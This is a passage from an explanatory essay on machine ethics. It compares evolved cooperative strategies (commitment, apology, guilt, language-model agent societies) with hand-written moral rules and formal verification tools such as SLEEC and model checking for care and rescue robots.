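Unlike these agents, those in the commitment models of The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and their colleagues can make promises. They can propose deals that require compensation for defection, and if the partner refuses, they don't play.

Such deals create new ways to cheat. A fake committer accepts every deal and defects anyway. A commitment free-rider keeps any deal that someone else pays to arrange, but never proposes one and defects when there is no deal. With the usual benefit of 3 and cost of 1, suppose arranging a deal costs 0.2 (which two proposers share) and the compensation is 2. A proposer's encounters then turn out like this:

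| Partner | Partner earns | Proposer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 1.8 |
| Defector who refuses the deal | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | 1 | 0.8 |
| Commitment free-rider | 2 | 1.8 |

High enough compensation stops fakes from spreading through a population of proposers. A fake in such a population earns 1 while everyone else earns 1.9. If the compensation were only 0.5, the fake would earn 2.5 and its strategy would spread. When half the population proposes deals and the other half fakes them, the proposers earn more than the fakes if the compensation is above 1.15.

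Free-riders are harder to get rid of because they don't break deals. A single free-rider among proposers earns 2, slightly more than the proposers do, so its strategy spreads. But two free-riders who meet make no deal and earn nothing, which limits how common free-riders can become. With these numbers, a large population settles at about 95% proposers and 5% free-riders, and almost everyone cooperates.

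Unconditional cooperators are a bigger threat to the arrangement, even though they never cheat. They also avoid the cost of proposing deals, so they can replace the proposers, and a population of unconditional cooperators has no defence against fakes or defectors. Han, Pereira and their colleagues find that commitment does best when the cost of arranging a deal is low and the compensation is high enough. In their basic model, they assume that someone collects the compensation. Software agents that trade through a common platform might have such a collector, but a care robot and its patient probably would not.

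A player can save some of the cost of deals by judging its partner first. In Han, Pereira and colleagues' work on intention recognition, an agent estimates from past moves whether its partner intends to cooperate, and proposes a deal only if it is not confident enough. In the example above, suppose a partner will either cooperate unconditionally or refuse any deal and defect. If *p* is the probability that it will cooperate, trusting it without a deal earns 3*p* − 1 on average and proposing a deal earns 1.8*p*, so trusting is better if *p* is above about 83%. If deals cost less, the agent needs to be surer of its partner before trusting it without a deal.

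### Apology

Players also defect by accident. If this happens once between two Tit for Tat players, they take turns defecting in retaliation, and each earns 10 instead of 20 over the next ten rounds. An apology could end the retaliation, but exploitative players can apologise too.

*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) concludes from models of this kind that an apology works only if it is hard to fake, costly, or both. To see why, suppose that an apology in the donation game is a payment to the victim, who then forgives the defection. A player that defects and apologises in every round earns 3 points minus the payment each time, compared with 2 for cooperating, so insincere apology is the better strategy if the payment is below 1. If the payment is above 1, deliberate defection earns less than cooperating, but a player that has defected by mistake still gains by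 apologising, as long as the payment is less than the 10 points it would lose in a ten-round feud.

The model leaves out much of what people mean by an apology, including regret, but it still provides a useful design constraint for artificial agents that make mistakes. An apology should require the agent to give something up, because otherwise its partners have no reason to treat it as evidence of what the agent will do next.

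### When guilt spreads

*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* points out that guilt goes with reparations, acceptance of punishment and even self-punishment, which make it look like a handicap. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that guilt could evolve because it makes defection less attractive. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) also cites an experiment in which previously uncooperative players became more cooperative after Ketelaar and Au made them feel guilty during a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

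The 2023 paper extends a model that Pereira and colleagues published in 2017, in which guilt is a reduction in payoff that an agent imposes on itself after doing wrong. It compares non-social guilt, where an agent considers only its own conduct, with social guilt, where the agent also gives up some payoff to find out about its partner and feels guilty only if the partner would too.

A simplified ten-round game shows the difference. Everyone defects in the first round. A guiltless player keeps defecting, while a player with non-social guilt loses 2 points to guilt and cooperates for the remaining nine rounds. Two players with non-social guilt earn 16 points each, but one who meets a guiltless player loses 11 points while the guiltless player gains 27. Guiltless players therefore take over a population of players with non-social guilt when anyone can meet anyone.

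Suppose players with social guilt give up 1 unit of payoff to check their partner. When two of them play each other, they earn 15 each. Against a guiltless player they lose only the 1 unit, and the guiltless player gets nothing. Social guilt can therefore resist exploitation, but it can't spread from a single agent in a large population, because that agent would lose payoff on checks and never find a suitable partner. With these numbers, it spreads once more than one sixteenth of the population has it.

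Social guilt can also lose its advantage when nearly everyone has it. Checking other players is then a waste, so a player with non-social guilt earns 16 against the others' 15. If players with non-social guilt become common, guiltless ones can return.

The result also depends on which agents meet. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, guilt spreads across a wider range of costs when agents interact only with their neighbours in a network, and even non-social guilt can survive in clusters. In the example above, if half of each player's meetings are with its own type, a rare guiltless player earns 27 in half its meetings and 0 in the other half. Its average of 13.5 is less than the 16 that players with non-social guilt earn among themselves.

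The paper is meant to help engineers design cooperative multi-agent systems. For them, "guilt" is a convenient name for a penalty followed by a change of behaviour, and nothing in the model depends on the agent feeling bad. The model also explains why an agent that blames itself regardless of its partner's conduct is easy to exploit, a weakness the designer might otherwise discover only after releasing the agent.

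### Language models as hunter-gatherers

All the agents described so far are short strings, small sets of rules or small networks. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, instead used a large language model, GPT-5-mini, to run each member of a simulated prehistoric society. The agents gather plants, hunt animals that are easier to kill when agents cooperate, give one another health points, send messages, rob, fight and have children.

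A prompt gives each agent one of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also care about relatives. Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents care about everyone. Each run starts with two agents of each type, and children always inherit their parents' type.

The researchers ran a baseline with plentiful resources, two rounds of communication before each action, and moral types that everyone could see. They then changed one condition at a time by making food scarce, allowing only one round of communication, or hiding the types. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

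| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern partly by what they call the cost of moral judgement. Reciprocal agents must judge who deserves their help, and when agents' types are hidden, they sometimes mistake a cooperative agent for a selfish one and lose a useful partner. Universal agents avoid this mistake because they help everyone, and others can quickly see that they are cooperative. Fixed strategies in a standard prisoner's dilemma can't show this effect, because they have no beliefs about each other that could be wrong.

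The results support the explanation less well than the paper suggests. The paper says universal agents lead when judgement is difficult, and cites both hidden types and reduced communication as cases of this. But with reduced communication, reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two. The paper also says selfish agents were strongly disfavoured in every setting, but in the baseline they survived as often as reciprocal agents.

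There were so few runs that even the clearest difference could be due to chance. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types and in four of the eight baseline runs. If hiding types had no effect and these eight survivals were spread at random across the twelve runs, all four hidden-type runs would be among the eight about 14% of the time.

The setup also put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Newborns have very little health and usually need food from a parent, but selfish agents, by definition, give their children no care after birth. They might have done well in a world where newborns could feed themselves. Zhou and colleagues also report that selfish agents killed one another when food was scarce, because they saw each other as competitors, but that this happened rarely.

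The experiment shows little about how a machine might evolve morality, because the researchers wrote the four types and there was no mutation to produce a fifth. Selection only changed how common each type was, as in Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier models. The experiment also isn't independent evidence of how human morality arose, since language models learn from text that already contains a great deal of human writing about fairness, family and free-riders.

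GPT-5 correctly guessed an agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time in the baseline, 78% without the agents' memory module, and 67% with a simpler agent design. This is some evidence that a moral instruction in a prompt can produce recognisable behaviour in a language model, but that how consistently it does so depends on the software around the model.

### Strategies that pass from one model to the next

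In cultural evolution, each generation passes on things that the next can adopt, such as advice. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tried this with language models in 2024. Their agents could give resources to others, who received twice the amount given. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. The highest-scoring half of each generation survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

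Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with higher average scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could also give up some of their own resources to punish others, only the Claude groups improved. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so knowing which model a group used was not enough to predict whether it would cooperate.

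In early 2025 Richard Willis and colleagues asked language models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. They then used evolutionary game theory to see which attitudes would spread. Here too, the models differed in whether their aggressive or cooperative strategies did better.

Unlike Axelrod's random strings, these populations started with whatever the models had absorbed in training, so both training and selection shaped the outcome. The findings are about real machines, unlike results about 70-letter strings, but they may date quickly. Developers have since replaced all three models Vallinder and Hughes compared, and a newer version could start with different habits and its descendants could evolve differently.

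## Does either approach show that the behaviour is right?

Suppose the players in the repeated donation game belong to two equally large groups, the Reds and the Blues, and meet members of both equally often. An impartial player uses Tit for Tat with everyone. A partisan uses it only with its own group and always defects against the other. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a 0.9 probability of another round, a single player can expect to earn these averages:

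| | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is partisan |
|---|---|---|
| **Impartial player** | 20 | 9.5 |
| **Partisan player** | 11.5 | 10 |

Selection therefore preserves whichever is already the norm, impartiality or partisanship. Punishment can entrench partisanship further. If partisans also defect against members of their own group who cooperate with outsiders, a lone impartial player's average falls to −1.

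A designer who ran this simulation would learn which behaviour lasts under which conditions, but not which behaviour is right. In the 18th century, David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. To get from "partisanship is stable" to "agents ought to be partisan", the designer would need another premise, such as "whatever selection preserves is right". Under that premise, the behaviour of both populations would be right, and so would that of the robots whose lights misled their rivals.

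The philosopher Sharon Street has raised a related worry about people's moral attitudes. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors leave descendants, so if some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours matched them. Street concludes that we should give up the idea that such truths exist. Others reply that people can also reach moral beliefs by reflection, as they do mathematical ones. The worry also applies to hand-written moral codes, because natural selection shaped the attitudes of the people who write them.

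### Is cooperation the point of morality?

In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, Pereira argues that morality exists so that members of a population can cooperate to their common advantage. He regards moral rules as mechanisms that societies adopt to flourish over generations, and thinks people who understand these mechanisms well enough can transfer them to machines. If he is right, a simulation that shows what sustains cooperation also shows something morally important.

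This reply distinguishes the two populations above, since everyone earns 20 in one and 10 in the other. But it depends on whose benefit counts towards the common advantage. Suppose a patient needs help and will never be able to return it. In the donation game she receives benefits and gives none, so her moves are the same as a defector's, and Tit for Tat stops helping her after the first round. Pereira writes that cooperation should benefit "every deserving one", but explaining how cooperation survives does not determine who is deserving.

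Cooperation can also serve bad ends. Pereira mentions drone speedboats that attack enemy ships in coordinated swarms, which he calls "an ethics in which machines act together", and imagines drones that drive migrants away from water wells. He uses these examples to show why designers should study whole populations of machines, and doesn't present them as good conduct. He also wants machines to be able to refuse immoral orders, unlike the defendants at Nuremberg who said they had only followed orders. But a machine that refuses such an order may have to stop cooperating with its own side, so it needs a standard other than cooperation for judging the order.

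Howard and Muntean's moral functionalism suggests a different defence, that an evolved network with the right dispositions has the virtue, whatever its origin. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks a network can't have moral traits, but vices are dispositions too. If a network reliably rescues Reds and leaves Blues in the water, functionalism alone doesn't settle whether to call that stable trait loyalty or bigotry.

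Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whom Howard and Muntean cite, developed a version of functionalism that does supply a standard. Roughly, rightness is whatever best fits the role that "right" plays in people's moral thinking once they have reflected on it. This standard comes from human thought, so a designer would still have to check the evolved behaviour against it.

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons object to such definitions with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They imagine a planet whose inhabitants use "right" to guide their actions, as we do, but whose moral thinking picks out a different property. The definition implies that we and the inhabitants mean different things by the word and so don't really disagree, although we seem to. Two populations of agents that evolved different norms would raise the same problem.

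### Gudmunsen's argument for evolution

Someone could accept all this and still prefer evolution because only an evolved machine could be a moral agent in its own right. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a cautious version of this view. His argument has five main premises:

1. A moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. It needs states that work like beliefs and intentions, but it doesn't have to be conscious.
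2. Responsibility requires autonomy, and an agent is autonomous only if no other agent is the causal source of most of its actions.
3. Today's machines fail this condition, because their actions come from their designers or from people whose judgements they copy.
4. Evolution is not an agent, so machines that evolve with little interference could be autonomous.
5. Evolution has already produced creatures that respond adequately to moral reasons, namely humans, and could do something similar in a computer.

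He concludes that evolving machines is the most promising way to make them moral agents.

To support the third premise, Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine with a vast database of human decisions. It finds the decision that matches its situation and acts on it. He thinks the machine responds to the same moral reasons as the person who made the decision, but isn't responsible, because it always defers to that person. The Prolog trolley program similarly rejects the push because a programmer wrote the rule. A network that people bred to match their own verdicts might also fail the test, even though it evolved.

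Gudmunsen thinks readers are most likely to reject his fifth premise. He expects simulations to produce cooperative dispositions like those of bees fairly easily. Chimpanzee-like capacities, which include emotions and some grasp of what others want, would be harder. But he thinks adequate moral agency also requires conceptual capacities, which let people generalise about moral reasons and put them into words, and these have evolved only once on Earth. Designers could recreate the environmental changes that may have produced these capacities in our ancestors, but he admits that other species went through the same changes without developing them.

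Gudmunsen's alternative is to add what evolution fails to supply. A large language model could turn a chimp-like agent's reasoning into concepts and feed them back to it as new reasons. Designers could also extract the agent's moral responses as a "moral module" and install it in a machine that already uses language. Both methods bring in a great deal of human thought, which could undermine the autonomy that was the reason for evolving the agent. He replies that people don't invent their own language either. But if an agent can borrow a language and remain autonomous, he needs to explain why it couldn't also remain autonomous after borrowing moral rules.

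Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that an evolved agent would behave well. Gudmunsen models moral agents on adult humans, who often act wrongly. To protect the machines' autonomy, he suggests that designers randomise and automate the simulated world and its first organisms, but this would also make it harder to steer evolution towards good conduct. He values such agents mainly because their non-human viewpoint could expose human biases. They would be most useful for this when they disagreed with us, but we would then have to work out whether an agent had noticed something we had missed or had merely evolved in a world where cruelty was an advantage.

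### Choosing a code

A programmer who encodes a moral rule at least knows which rule it is, but the program running successfully is no reason to think the rule is right. Someone has to choose the rule, and people disagree about particular cases such as euthanasia, about general moral theories, and about what morality is.

Agreement on a moral theory would not be enough either. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, imagines a community that unanimously accepts one theory and hires engineers to build a machine that follows it. If the theory is that the machine should maximise utility, they must first decide whether utility means pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else, whose utility counts, and for how long. Next they must decide whether the machine should calculate the results of each act or follow rules that usually have good results. Then they must choose an algorithm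 and adapt the machine to the place where it will work. Each step leaves enough room for interpretation that the machine might not reflect the morality everyone agreed on. Ethicists and engineers may each be unable to check the steps outside their own field.

Critics also object that a machine can follow a moral code without understanding it. If someone replaced `harm` with `blue` and `impermissible` with `square` throughout the trolley program, Prolog would prove that pushing the man is square by the same steps, because the words have a moral meaning only for the people who read them. Stenseke argues that people draw on other abilities when they apply moral theories, such as moral imagination and the capacity to revise a principle when it conflicts with their judgement of a case. Without those abilities, a machine may have the theory but lack the competence that makes the theory useful to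 people.

One reply is that a machine with a limited role only needs to behave acceptably in that role. When a patient refuses her medicine, a hospital might have its care robot offer it again an hour later and call a nurse if she refuses a second time. Kantians and utilitarians could both accept this, and the robot wouldn't need to understand why the patient's wishes matter. Stenseke points out that philosophers construct cases like the trolley problem to distinguish theories that often agree in everyday life, and that disagreement doesn't usually justify doing nothing.

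This reply is convincing when the task is narrow, the people it affects have had a say, and a human can take over. But someone still had to decide that protecting the patient's health justifies telling the nurse, even if the patient would rather keep her refusal private. She may not accept that decision even if the hospital does. The reply applies equally to an evolved controller that behaves acceptably in the same role, so it doesn't favour rule encoding.

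### Could a finite set of rules be enough?

If moral particularists are right, a community might never finish writing its code, even with unlimited time. Particularists think a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another, so they deny the generalist view that an act is right or wrong because of its relation to some principle.

Jeremy, the utilitarian advice program, adds up everyone's pleasure, for example, so a sadist's enjoyment of watching the man fall from the footbridge would count in favour of the push. Most people would think it counts for nothing, or makes the push worse. A generalist can change the rule to count only innocent pleasures. A particularist expects the new rule to have exceptions too, and sees no reason why the list of exceptions should ever end.

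If there are moral principles that settle every case, a finite program could contain them and would need only the facts of a case to judge it. More moderate generalists think that principles only identify considerations that count for or against an action. A program could then list all of these considerations and still have no rule for weighing them. If particularists are right, even the list is unreliable, because a consideration that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another.

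Any real machine can distinguish only a finite number of situations. If a care robot's program uses 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and in principle a programmer could write down a verdict for each. Particularism is compatible with such a table, but it suggests that there may not be a much shorter set of rules that gives the same verdicts, and that a 21st fact could make any of those verdicts wrong.

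Training a network may be easier than writing out a million verdicts, but an evolved network with the same 20 inputs has the same limitation, because it must give the same answer in two situations that differ only in the 21st fact. Particularism therefore gives less support to Howard and Muntean's networks than it first seems to.

Stenseke concludes that whichever side is right, the builder faces a huge number of details, including what the machine can perceive and do, how much time it has, and who else is there. A principle that requires a robot to pull a drowning person out of the water is no use if the robot has no arms.

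### Acting when theories disagree

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have proposed ways to act without first deciding which theory is true. The simplest is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be right, but this ignores the others, even if the right theory is more likely to be among them.

Another proposal is to score each action under every theory, multiply each score by the probability that the theory is correct, and add the results. Suppose the designers give a 60% probability to a theory that counts lives and 40% to double effect. In the footbridge case, pushing the man scores +4 under the first theory, for the net lives saved, and waiting scores 0 under both. If pushing scores −5 under double effect, its total is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 and the machine pushes the man. If it scores −7, the total is 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4 and the machine waits. Nothing in double effect determines how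 many lives a violation is worth. And if the designers treat the violation as infinitely bad, double effect decides the case even at a probability of 1%.

Treating the theories as voters avoids the need for a common scale. Suppose the theory that counts lives, double effect and triple effect have one vote each. They reject the push by two votes to one and allow diverting the trolley in the Loop case by two to one, as most visitors to Hauser and colleagues' website did. If the designers add two more theories that favour the push, one that counts years of life and one that counts satisfied preferences, the push wins by three votes to two. Designers can prevent this by giving each theory votes in proportion to its probability, but then they have to justify the probabilities.

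A simple vote also ignores how wrong an act is under each theory. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's "moral parliament" addresses this by giving each theory delegates in proportion to its probability and letting them bargain. The delegates for double effect might give way on minor matters in return for support in the footbridge case. The outcome depends on the rules for bargaining and on which other issues the delegates can trade.

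Stenseke suggests that competing moral theories can also be complementary tools for different contexts. In his story about three robots, a Kantian robot follows its duty and immediately jumps into a river to save a child. A utilitarian robot is still calculating when a fire needs urgent action, but it produces a fair plan for sharing the town's resources. But when two theories recommend different actions, choosing which one suits the context is itself a moral decision.

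These methods can't show that the theories they combine are right. If the designers included a theory that favours Reds over Blues, it would still get a share of the weight or the votes. People also disagree about whether to weigh theories or have them vote, and a vote can't settle that disagreement because it assumes that voting is the right method.

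## Which approach can people inspect and verify?

After a hospital chooses a code for its care robot, the staff still need a way to check that the robot follows it. People who call a system "transparent" may mean that someone can read it, trace how it reached a particular decision, get a reason for that decision, or prove that it will never make certain kinds of decisions. A system can be transparent in some of these senses but not others.

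The trolley program has all four. Anyone who knows a little Prolog can read its two rules and trace its verdict on pushing the man to the facts behind it, chiefly that the collision is a harm and a means to saving the five. Put in plain English, those facts are also the reason for the verdict. For new cases, the rules guarantee that the program will never permit an option with this combination of facts, because any such option counts as impermissible and the program has no other way to reach "permissible".

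Tit for Tat is even easier to read because it is only two lines long. If it defects in round six, its partner's defection in round five is the reason, and it is easy to prove that it never defects first. But nothing in the strategy explains why anyone should retaliate. If selection produced it, it arose only because players who retaliated this way earned more, even if people also consider it fair.

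Neural networks are harder to inspect, although very small ones are readable. The lifeboat network has a weight of 1 for places and −0.8 for swimmers, so five places and six swimmers total 0.2, and its output allows overloading the boat by one. The three cases used to select the network did not reveal this, but anyone can work it out from the weights.

The robots that shared food each had a neural network with 33 weights, and reading those would tell a person much less than reading the rules of a logic program. A computer could print every multiplication behind a robot's decision to share, but no single number stands for a harm or a duty, so the printout wouldn't contain a reason for the decision. The network is hard to interpret because its behaviour is encoded in weights, not because it evolved. A network that people had trained on their own verdicts would have the same problem, and Tit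 for Tat is just as readable when it evolves as when someone writes it.

### Proofs as explanations

Dyoub and colleagues argue that people can justifiably trust a machine only if its good behaviour has been verified and it can explain the causes of its decisions in language that an average user understands. They favour logic programming because logic rules are easy for people to follow and can represent causes.

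The trolley program supports the case for logic programs. Its explanation for refusing to push someone in front of the trolley is the proof that produced the refusal, so the explanation always matches the program's reasoning. By contrast, most people in Hauser and colleagues' study could not sufficiently justify distinguishing the push from diverting the trolley with a switch.

The program's explanations for permitting something are weaker, because it can report only that it found no objection. The user can't tell whether no objection exists or a programmer forgot to enter one.

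Answer set programming makes explanation harder, because a solver returns a whole set of conclusions instead of a proof of one. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, point out that this is a particular problem for experts in other fields who don't know the programming method. Their system, s(CASP), works backwards from a query, much as Prolog does, and turns the steps into a tree of justifications in natural language. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, survey several other methods, including some that explain why a program has no solution. These could help a user find which duties clash when a moral code's constraints rule out every available action.

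Large programs, such as the translation of the British Nationality Act, are hard to follow even when each rule is clear. A clear proof can also start from a wrong fact. Suppose a camera system misidentifies the man on the footbridge as a sack of sand. The program then has no record that the push harms anyone, so it permits the push through valid reasoning. The program can't detect the error, but someone reading its explanation might notice that the man is missing, which would be harder to see in a network's printout. Other facts, such as whether a harm is a means to an end, may come from a person's judgement instead of a camera.

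Experiments can test how well people understand such proofs. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports a study of software that explains conclusions drawn from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a subject. Ten participants generated proofs of the same conclusion by two methods and compared them. On one task, six found a shorter style of proof, called an elimination proof, easier to understand, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. The researchers concluded that the best method is often subjective. All ten participants often worked with this kind of logic, and the proofs had nothing to do with ethics, so the study provides little evidence about whether a nurse would understand a care robot's proof or trust the robot more after reading it.

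### What a model checker proves

An explanation covers one decision at a time. Researchers use formal verification to establish that a robot will never make a certain kind of decision. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes this as assessing whether a formal description of a system satisfies a specification written in logic. The most widely used version in this field is model checking, in which a program searches every possible execution of the system for one that violates the specification.

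Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to a robot that Winfield and other colleagues had built to stop people from falling into a hole. Before it acts, the robot simulates each available action and scores the outcome for everyone involved, for example 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. If some actions are safer for people than others, it picks the safest for them, even if that means bumping into someone to turn them away from the hole. In trials where other small robots played the humans, it saved a single "human" every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

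A model checker of this type needs a finite number of situations, so Dennis and her colleagues rewrote the decision procedure and replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each of the two humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

They proved that the robot always reaches its destination. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human. They instead proved the weaker claim that a human never falls in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human.

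This held for both humans, but a separate calculation gave the second human a 72% chance of falling. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its destination, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. The proof did not apply because there was no longer a safe path. The robot considers only one action at a time, so it can't account for a move preventing a later rescue. A hospital told only that its robot "provably rescues anyone it can safely reach" would probably not expect the robot's own move to put someone out of reach.

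The researchers also tested the decision procedure without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any mix of four outcomes: a human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, a human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. The model checker covered all 65,536 combinations. The procedure selected an action that would put a human in the hole only if every other action would do the same.

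Another result showed that the procedure sends the robot into the hole only if every alternative would also put the robot in the hole, put a human there, or involve a human in a collision. The robot will therefore fall into the hole rather than bump into someone. Dennis and her colleagues acknowledge that their ranking can't make an exception when a minor problem for a human would prevent the robot's destruction. People still have to judge whether the priorities are sensible, because the proof establishes only that the procedure follows them.

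It also assumes that the robot's simulator predicts outcomes correctly, and it applies to the rewritten procedure, not to the program that controlled the physical robots. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a checker that avoids the second problem by examining the code the agent will run. The agent is a BDI agent, which means it explicitly represents its beliefs, desires and intentions. One property the checker can test is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. If its position sensor is faulty, the agent can satisfy this property while it is somewhere else.

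*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that designers leave a system's high-level decisions to a component of this kind so that they can verify those decisions. ETHAN, described in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), takes plans from a separate planner and ranks them by the ethical principles they violate. Model checking confirmed that ETHAN chooses a plan that violates a principle only if every other plan is worse. The check didn't cover the planner, which might never suggest the best plan.

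None of these systems needs Prolog, so model checking gives designers a reason to write decisions as explicit rules, but not specifically as logic programs.

### Checking the rules before the robot

SLEEC is a framework for writing social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements as rules that software can check. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules govern how a system responds to particular circumstances and do not set its overall objectives. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use the example of a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. With simpler names, one of its rules is:

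```
when PersonOnFloor then CallForHelp within 4 minutes
unless (not personAgrees) then not CallForHelp within 4 minutes
```

A default rule in a logic program can have an exception, and that exception can have its own exception. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a rule under which a robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them anyway if the user is highly distressed. The paper points out that earlier versions treated "unless" as a kind of "or", which leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several such clauses.

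SLEEC's main toolkit translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for the sequences of events a system may go through, with a special event to mark each unit of time. Although SLEEC is not logic programming, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows that logic programming tools can also reason with its rules.

The home robot must also call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must call by the third minute, but the rule above forbids it to call before the fourth. The toolkit detects this conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues suggest reducing the ban to one minute. That makes the rules consistent, but the robot could then call a minute after any refusal, even if there is no fire. An exception for fires would protect the person's wishes better. *Operationalizing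 Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a rule protecting the user's privacy and autonomy blocks a notification to her caregiver.

Another tool checks the whole set of rules against the robot's purpose. This check showed that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, who can't agree to it. The British Nationality Act program made a similar mistake with abandoned babies, treating the absence of a "yes" as a "no". The researchers changed the consent exception so that it applies only if the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers.

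Once the rules are consistent, the toolkit can check a model of the robot's design against them. In one design, the robot went on fetching ingredients for a meal after the person fell. The checker returned a sequence of events in which the robot took five minutes to call for help, one minute more than the rule allows. An engineer can use such a counterexample directly because it shows how the design breaks the rule.

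Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, tested the method with five experts from fields including law, ethics, psychology and engineering. The experts wrote rules for a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress, and the researchers added some of their own. The toolkit found eight conflicting pairs among the 17 drone rules and three among the 21 dressing rules. The experts agreed that all 11 were real conflicts.

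Not all of the conflicts were moral disagreements, however. In the dressing robot's case, they arose mainly because experts had used different names for the same capability. Many of the rules involved abilities that the machines didn't have, so the researchers could check only two of the drone's rules and five of the dressing robot's against the designs. Each design broke one of the rules checked. The experts found the tool useful but asked for better explanations of what caused a conflict.

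Checking also becomes slow with more rules and longer deadlines. When the researchers made every deadline eight times longer, the search for redundant rules in the full set of 21 did not finish within six hours on a large server. These checks happen before anyone deploys the robot, so a few hours may be acceptable, but a hospital could easily have more than 21 rules.

The subject now has its own workshop, the International Workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots, whose topics include the specification and verification of ethical behaviour (FEAR, 2026). According to *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026), Radu Calinescu introduced the SLEEC framework at the accompanying tutorial in Manchester in November 2026. The related tutorial paper, *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), covers the whole process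 for a dressing robot, from collecting people's requirements to checking the software design.

### What can be proved about evolved agents

In a small game, a designer can prove that certain strategies won't spread. Suppose everyone in a large population plays Tit for Tat in the repeated donation game, with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a 0.9 probability of another round. The three-letter encoding (opening move, reply to cooperation, reply to defection) allows only eight strategies, so the designer can calculate what a single newcomer would earn with each.

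| Newcomer | Expected earnings |
|---|---|
| **CCD** (Tit for Tat) | 20 |
| **CCC** | 20 |
| **DCC** | 18.3 |
| **CDC** | 11.5 |
| **DCD** | 11.1 |
| **DDC** | 10.6 |
| **CDD** | 4.7 |
| **DDD** | 3 |

No newcomer earns more than the 20 that the others get from one another. This guarantee covers every strategy that the encoding allows, but it holds only for these conditions. If the probability of another round fell to 0.3, a Tit for Tat player would expect about 2.9 and a constant defector 3. CCC also ties with Tit for Tat, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the drift that lets defectors back in.

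The guarantee covers which strategies spread through a population, whereas the proof by Dennis and her colleagues covers what a single robot does. A defector can still appear in a stable population and exploit each new partner for a round before selection removes it. Someone designing a market for software agents may accept that, but a patient wants to know what her own care robot will do.

How much can be proved about an individual evolved agent again depends on how it is represented. Axelrod's 70-letter players use 64 letters to store one reply for each possible three-round history, so a computer can check every reply. A computer could also test a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs on every combination of inputs and prove that it never takes a particular action, even if nobody understands its weights. There are far too many possible camera images to test a network on all of them.

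Designers of more complex evolved agents usually have to rely on repeated tests. If a robot misbehaves in 1% of situations, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests. This figure assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the robot will meet. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, cites the objection that testers can hardly identify every critical scenario. The results also may not apply to a robot's descendants, since a single mutation can change behaviour sharply, as it often did in the food-sharing robots.

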